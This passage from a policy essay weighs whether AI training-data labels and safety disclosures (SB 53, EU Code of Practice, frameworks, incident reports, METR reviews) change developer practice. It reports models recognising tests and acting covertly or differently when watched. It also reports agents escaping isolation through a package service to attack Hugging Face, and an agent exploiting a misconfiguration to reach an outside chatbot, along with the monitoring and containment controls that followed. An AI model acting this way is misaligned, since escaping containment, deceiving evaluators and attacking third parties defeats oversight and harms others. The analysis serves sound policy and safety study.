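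Other results suggest that removing data on one subject somewhat weakens models on neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed whole documents that made up the most medical fifth of their training text. This barely changed how well models of up to 1 billion parameters predicted general text, but the damage on biology questions was roughly a third of the damage on medical ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists expense, filtering errors and lower dataset quality as obstacles. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so the harm at that scale is still uncertain.

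Filtering also protects less than a "yes" on a label might suggest. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted long attempts to retrain them on the missing subject, but they could still use dangerous information that a person included in the prompt. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that people with a protein model's weights and suitable data could restore the lost ability with few resources.

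A government institute can test a model for dangerous knowledge without seeing the training data, so it needs a label less than an author looking for a pirated book does. In some markets, a label could even discourage developers from filtering dangerous material out of training data. A drug company might choose a different model if it read that virology had been filtered out. Publishing the filter's keywords would also help people work out what to put back. Test results would be safer to disclose, and governments would be the main readers.

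### Does filling in a datasheet change the data?

There is little evidence for supporters' common argument that writing documentation makes engineers notice problems, partly because the best-known experiment tested people who read a datasheet, not people who wrote one. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Karen Boyd (2021) asked 23 participants to think aloud while they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. This suggests that datasheets can help engineers who receive a dataset from someone else, but it doesn't show that the dataset's creator would learn anything by writing one.

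Amy Heger and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing that. They interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions about their own datasets. The participants generally did not connect the questions with the ethical problems the questions were meant to bring out. They also struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. These results point the other way, but they are also weak evidence because the study covered 14 people at one company and had no comparison group.

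Writing a datasheet can uncover problems when the author has to investigate the data. In 2021 Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection that Google had used to train its BERT language model. The collection supposedly held 11,038 books, but by going through the files they found only 7,185 different ones, as well as many books whose copyright notices forbade redistribution. An engineer could have completed the same section of the form by writing "about 11,000 free books" without noticing either problem.

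A fairly cheap experiment could test which kinds of disclosure lead engineers to fix faulty data. Researchers could give several hundred engineers datasets with planted faults, randomly assign each engineer to write a general description, report specific measurements or write nothing, and count how many faults each group fixed. I expect the engineers who report measurements to fix the most faults, but they might fix only the faults they were asked to measure.

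### The practices compared

| Practice | What a label could state | Who could check | Cost in model ability | Who would react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honouring opt-outs | Crawler names, date and rule applied, share of text removed | Site owners, in part | Close to none in small models; some loss in medicine | Publishers, regulators |
| Avoiding pirated sources | Pirate libraries used, yes or no; share of books bought or licensed | Courts, regulators, insiders; authors through membership queries | None if the developer buys the same books; more if it uses only open text | Authors, business buyers |
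| Removing illegal images | Hash scan run, yes or no; date and number removed | Regulators; anyone qualified, if the data are open | Negligible | Prosecutors, business buyers |
| Filtering personal data | Kinds of data covered and miss rate for each | Regulators with a sample of the data | Probably small for fixed patterns; high for all names | Data protection authorities, some users |
| Keeping test questions out | Share of each test found in the data; score on the rest | Outsiders who write new questions | Negligible, though scores may fall | Business buyers, rivals |
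| Filtering dangerous knowledge | Share of text removed; score on a standard test | Evaluators with access to the model | Low in general; some loss in related subjects | Governments |

Loss of model ability is a weak reason to skip most of these practices. Secrecy and legal risk better explain developers' reluctance, especially for pirated books. The hash scan looks like the best candidate for a label because it is cheap to run, skipping it is hard to defend, and whether a developer ran it is easy to state as a fact. Opt-outs come next because website owners have their own evidence of whether developers honored them.

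### Rewriting one vague line

A developer that now writes "publicly available web data" could write something like this instead, with its own names and figures:

> Our crawler, NewBot, collected pages from 1 March 2025 to 31 May 2026. We also used the 12 Common Crawl releases listed below. On 1 June 2026 we read the current robots.txt file of every site in both sources and deleted all pages, old and new, from sites that blocked NewBot or Common Crawl. This removed 7% of the text. The attached file names every site that supplied more than 100 of the remaining pages.

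Suppose a regional newspaper has blocked NewBot since February 2026 and finds its own domain in the file. The Internet Archive's copies of its robots.txt confirm the date of the block, so the newspaper can show that the statement is false without seeing any training data. If its server logs also record visits from NewBot in April, it has evidence that the crawler ignored the block. The newspaper can complain to the AI Office, which can demand the deletion records and fine the developer for a misleading answer. It can also use the file as evidence in court.

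The developer's lawyers would think of this before approving the statement. They could ask the engineers to run the deletion properly, which would probably do little harm to the model's performance, or they could return to the vague wording if the law allowed it. The pressure comes from publishers, regulators and courts. A person choosing a chatbot would have no use for a list of millions of websites, although a business customer might ask the developer to repeat the statement in a contract.

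Even with the new line, the developer could buy the newspaper's articles from a data broker, which the statement doesn't cover, or leave the newspaper out of the file. To close these gaps, the statement would need to cover every source of web text, and an inspector would need to compare the file with the data.

Competitors could also use the file to learn where the developer finds its text, which is xAI's complaint about AB 2013. A lookup page would reveal less, because the newspaper would see only its own entry after proving that it controls its domain, as website owners already do for search engines.

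## Whether publishing safety information improves safety work

Most safety work happens after a developer has chosen its training data. A law can require the developer to publish its safety test results, the rules it has set itself in a safety framework, or the incidents in which a model did something dangerous. Each kind of disclosure gives employees a different reason to change what they do.

Publishing a test result requires running the test, so a team that has never measured how often its agents ignore an order to stop would have to measure it, and might find a problem. Published results also let outsiders compare developers, provided they all run the same test. SB 53 doesn't name any tests, so each developer picks its own and can quietly drop one if the results become embarrassing.

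A framework commits the company in advance. If the company has written that a model with certain hacking skills needs extra safeguards, an engineer who wants to delay a launch can cite that commitment. SB 53 strengthens the engineer's position. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the law prohibits retaliation against staff who assess or manage risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Companies can still avoid being held to a commitment, most easily by wording it more vaguely.

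Incident reports leave developers less room to choose favourable facts, particularly when the victim is another company. They also reveal failures that are too rare for tests to find reliably. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 300 tasks would miss it about 74% of the time, but a company whose agents do a million tasks a day would have about 1,000 cases daily. However, a careful developer can appear worse than a careless one, because a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report.

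California receives incident reports in confidence and, as Skadden notes, will publish only anonymised annual totals. Investors won't be able to tell from these totals which developer had the incidents.

### People who never chose the model

Users have very little reason to react to information about severe risks. Suppose that moving all of one developer's customers to a safer rival would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a thousand. That would be worth $1 million a year to the public. If the damage fell evenly on 100 million people, each person would gain one cent a year.

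Customers cannot switch away from a model they do not use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, so no customer had chosen it or could have avoided it. Pressure to prevent such incidents has to come from regulators, investors, possible victims or the developer's own staff.

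### Frameworks under the new laws

Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified when they would pause development. Grading the current frameworks on the same criteria would help measure what has changed since the laws took effect. The changes in individual documents are mixed.

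OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* is voluntary and dates from 2023, with a major revision in April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU. The older framework still covers practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

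If a company can be fined for breaking one document but not the other, it has a reason to put only its minimum commitments in the enforceable one and its more ambitious ones in the other. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, which may limit this practice. But the split makes it less likely that a developer's most demanding promises will become legally binding.

The EU rules do seem to have led OpenAI to cover an additional risk. In April 2025 the company stopped treating persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must manage, and OpenAI's new framework covers it. But OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand, so the Code may not have led to much testing so far.

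For other risks, such as cyberattacks, the new framework sets out tiers of capability. OpenAI uses tests as rough indicators of whether a model has reached a tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. An outsider can't repeat that judgment the way a laboratory can repeat a sodium test, though it may well be the right way to assess a complicated system. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. It isn't clear that they would have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

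The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires developers to define who oversees each severe risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Developers must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Naming the owner of a risk takes little effort and gives that person a reason to care about it, but it changes little if they have no power to stop a launch.

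The clearest weakening came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise from its voluntary policy to hold back training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, as TIME reported. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, but Anthropic's main explanation was that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. The same revision increased disclosure by introducing regular Risk Reports. By August, Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

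Disclosure can bring a problem to light. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Staff might have found the gap without writing a report, so this is only weak evidence that writing one helped.

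### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards the framework required at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

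OpenAI replied that the rule's wording was ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it has no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. It had explained its reading of the rule in the safety report it published with the model.

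This argument was possible because the Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report within days of the launch. But OpenAI could respond by interpreting its own sentence, which was much easier than adding safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, since companies write their own plans and can change them.

The size of the fine also matters. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If delaying a launch by a month to add safeguards would cost a developer $50 million, the developer would lose less by launching on time, even if a fine were certain, unless the state counted dozens of violations or customers left. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. In Europe, the Commission has asked developers many questions about safety but has not announced a breach.

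### Training to the test

The main objection to publishing test results is that developers will raise their scores without improving the model. Something similar happened in medicine after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that hospitals operated on healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse.

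AI developers have a similar opportunity when they choose which version of a model to submit. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model came second on LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and hadn't released it. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch. LMArena measures popularity, but a developer could just as easily pick the best of 27 versions for a safety test.

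A harder problem is that models can recognise tests. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding a mistake or failing a test on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited the reasoning to remove these statements, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

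Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In one set of automated checks, the model's output included suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists awareness of being tested among the limits of its risk assessment.

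Disclosure may discourage developers from investigating whether their models recognise safety tests and behave differently in them. A company that can publish a failure rate of 0.4% has little to gain from finding out what the rate would be if the model did not recognise the test. Disclosure does not cause the problem, since models could learn to recognise tests even if developers published no scores.

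### Hidden questions and outside evaluators

Supporters of published results reasonably suggest keeping test questions secret to counter simple cheating. MLCommons, an industry group, wrote 24,000 prompts for its AILuminate safety test and keeps half hidden. If a model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests in the public half but only 88% in the hidden half, its developer probably trained it on the public prompts.

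Keeping tests secret doesn't help if the model can tell that any strange request is likely to be a test. Tests based on real work are harder to recognise. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI tests a new model by replaying records of earlier tasks from Codex, its coding tool, before letting staff use the model for ordinary work. A developer could publish the results of such replays alongside its usual scores, but outsiders can't easily run the replays themselves because the records contain the company's private work.

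Outside evaluators also have limits. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR could test the model for ten business days, but it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. Ten business days is probably enough to notice a badly inflated claim, but it is a short time to find a rare fault.

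Developers could also disclose more about their methods. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that most developers publish many test results but describe the tests too briefly for others to repeat them. For a safety test, a reader would want to know which version of the model the developer tested, how many attempts it made, whether the usual safeguards were on and how often the model mentioned being tested. Readers who had the last figure would have known to treat the 0.4% with caution. Developers already have most of this information, so publishing it would take little extra work.

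*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, called this general approach "trust but verify". It recommended legal protection for outside evaluators as well as for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

### METR's corrections to Anthropic's reports

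METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports, often with access to unpublished material. These reviews are some of the best evidence of what an informed reader can add.

Some of the corrections were to the reasoning. METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI taking over research and development. In a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed two drafts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and had expected a similar revision.

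METR's November reviews concerned a more important claim. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a best estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. A reader of the public report would reasonably have assumed a lower number.

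The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has greatly accelerated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

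METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Anthropic might have reached that conclusion anyway, and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to be careful. But METR's access to the private figures probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep the more comfortable wording.

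Readers still have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and which findings depended on them. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked its publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. Even when a developer removes nothing, an evaluator that hopes for future access may soften its language unasked.

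These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote, but it is too early to know whether they changed its safety work. Now that Anthropic has acknowledged meeting the threshold, an outside reader could check whether it has tightened security or slowed any training as a result.

### Why OpenAI changed its containment

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is the clearest recent example of a developer changing how it trains models for safety reasons. The company also published an unusual amount about what went wrong, so supporters of disclosure may be tempted to cite the case.

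In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. Its agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, they used an internal service for downloading software packages, first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face without being told to, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the main model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

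A smaller failure followed on 20 September, when an agent training to search for information found a misconfigured setting in its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

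The company described its new controls in November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They correspond closely to what had failed:

| Failure | Later control |
|---|---|
| Nobody was monitoring the main model in the July incident | OpenAI monitors all output from its frontier models during research |
| Agents reached the internet through a package service | Three layers of isolation cut frontier training off from the internet |
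| A faulty setting let an agent contact a chatbot | Two further, independent layers block outside connections |
| Stopping the job took two and a half hours | A central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |

This match suggests that the incidents were the main cause. A company mostly trying to satisfy a regulator would probably have started with the regulator's list of questions. The September pause is especially strong evidence because it began on the day of the failure, before investors, journalists or officials could have reacted to a published account. The controls are also expensive. According to Constantin, the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, which a company would be unlikely to spend just to improve a document.

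OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the changes in August: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, then its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. This published rule may therefore have helped slow training. However, OpenAI had adopted the rule before SB 53 became law, and it began rewriting the framework around the time the rule started to matter.

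Government pressure may also have contributed. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, and in November it asked OpenAI what the company had changed since the incidents. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's November document covers both subjects, and the company may have written it partly for officials. But OpenAI had applied the new monitoring to Astra's tool use by 7 August, more than two weeks before the Commission sent its first formal requests.

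Publication may have mattered more for keeping the changes in place. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the July incident themselves, so OpenAI couldn't easily play it down later. OpenAI had also announced a 35-second limit, so it would be embarrassed if the next incident took two hours to stop. The best test of whether publication changes practice would be to look at other developers. If companies that had no such incident cut their own training off from the internet after reading OpenAI's account, the account would be a much more likely cause there than at OpenAI.

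### Safety disclosures that could change practice

The food cases suggest looking for a clear figure that outsiders can check and that a developer can't improve more easily by rewording the disclosure than by making the model safer. Scores on tests that the developer chose meet these conditions least well. Keeping the test questions hidden helps, but not if the model behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test. Safety frameworks do better when they contain a definite trigger. "We will not give staff access to a model that fails test X" is easy to check, unlike a promise to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

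In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. A document that a developer needs to continue training has more influence than one it publishes afterwards. But an outside evaluator would have to read the document first, because otherwise the developer would be approving its own training run.

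Of the disclosures that already exist, detailed incident reports are the most likely to improve safety work. A useful report would name the developer and explain what caused the incident, how long it took for anyone to notice and for the model to stop, and what has been changed since. The law should punish hiding an incident much more heavily than having one, because otherwise the easiest way for a developer to keep a clean record is to stop looking for incidents. Incident counts are also a poor choice for labels until developers monitor their models equally well, since those who monitor less will find fewer incidents.

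The time a developer takes to stop a model would be a better figure, because an evaluator can measure it without waiting for an accident. The evaluator could start a harmless job that tries to reach the internet, without warning the staff on duty, and publish how long they took to notice and stop it. A developer might game this by keeping its staff always ready for a drill, but they would then also be ready for a real escape.
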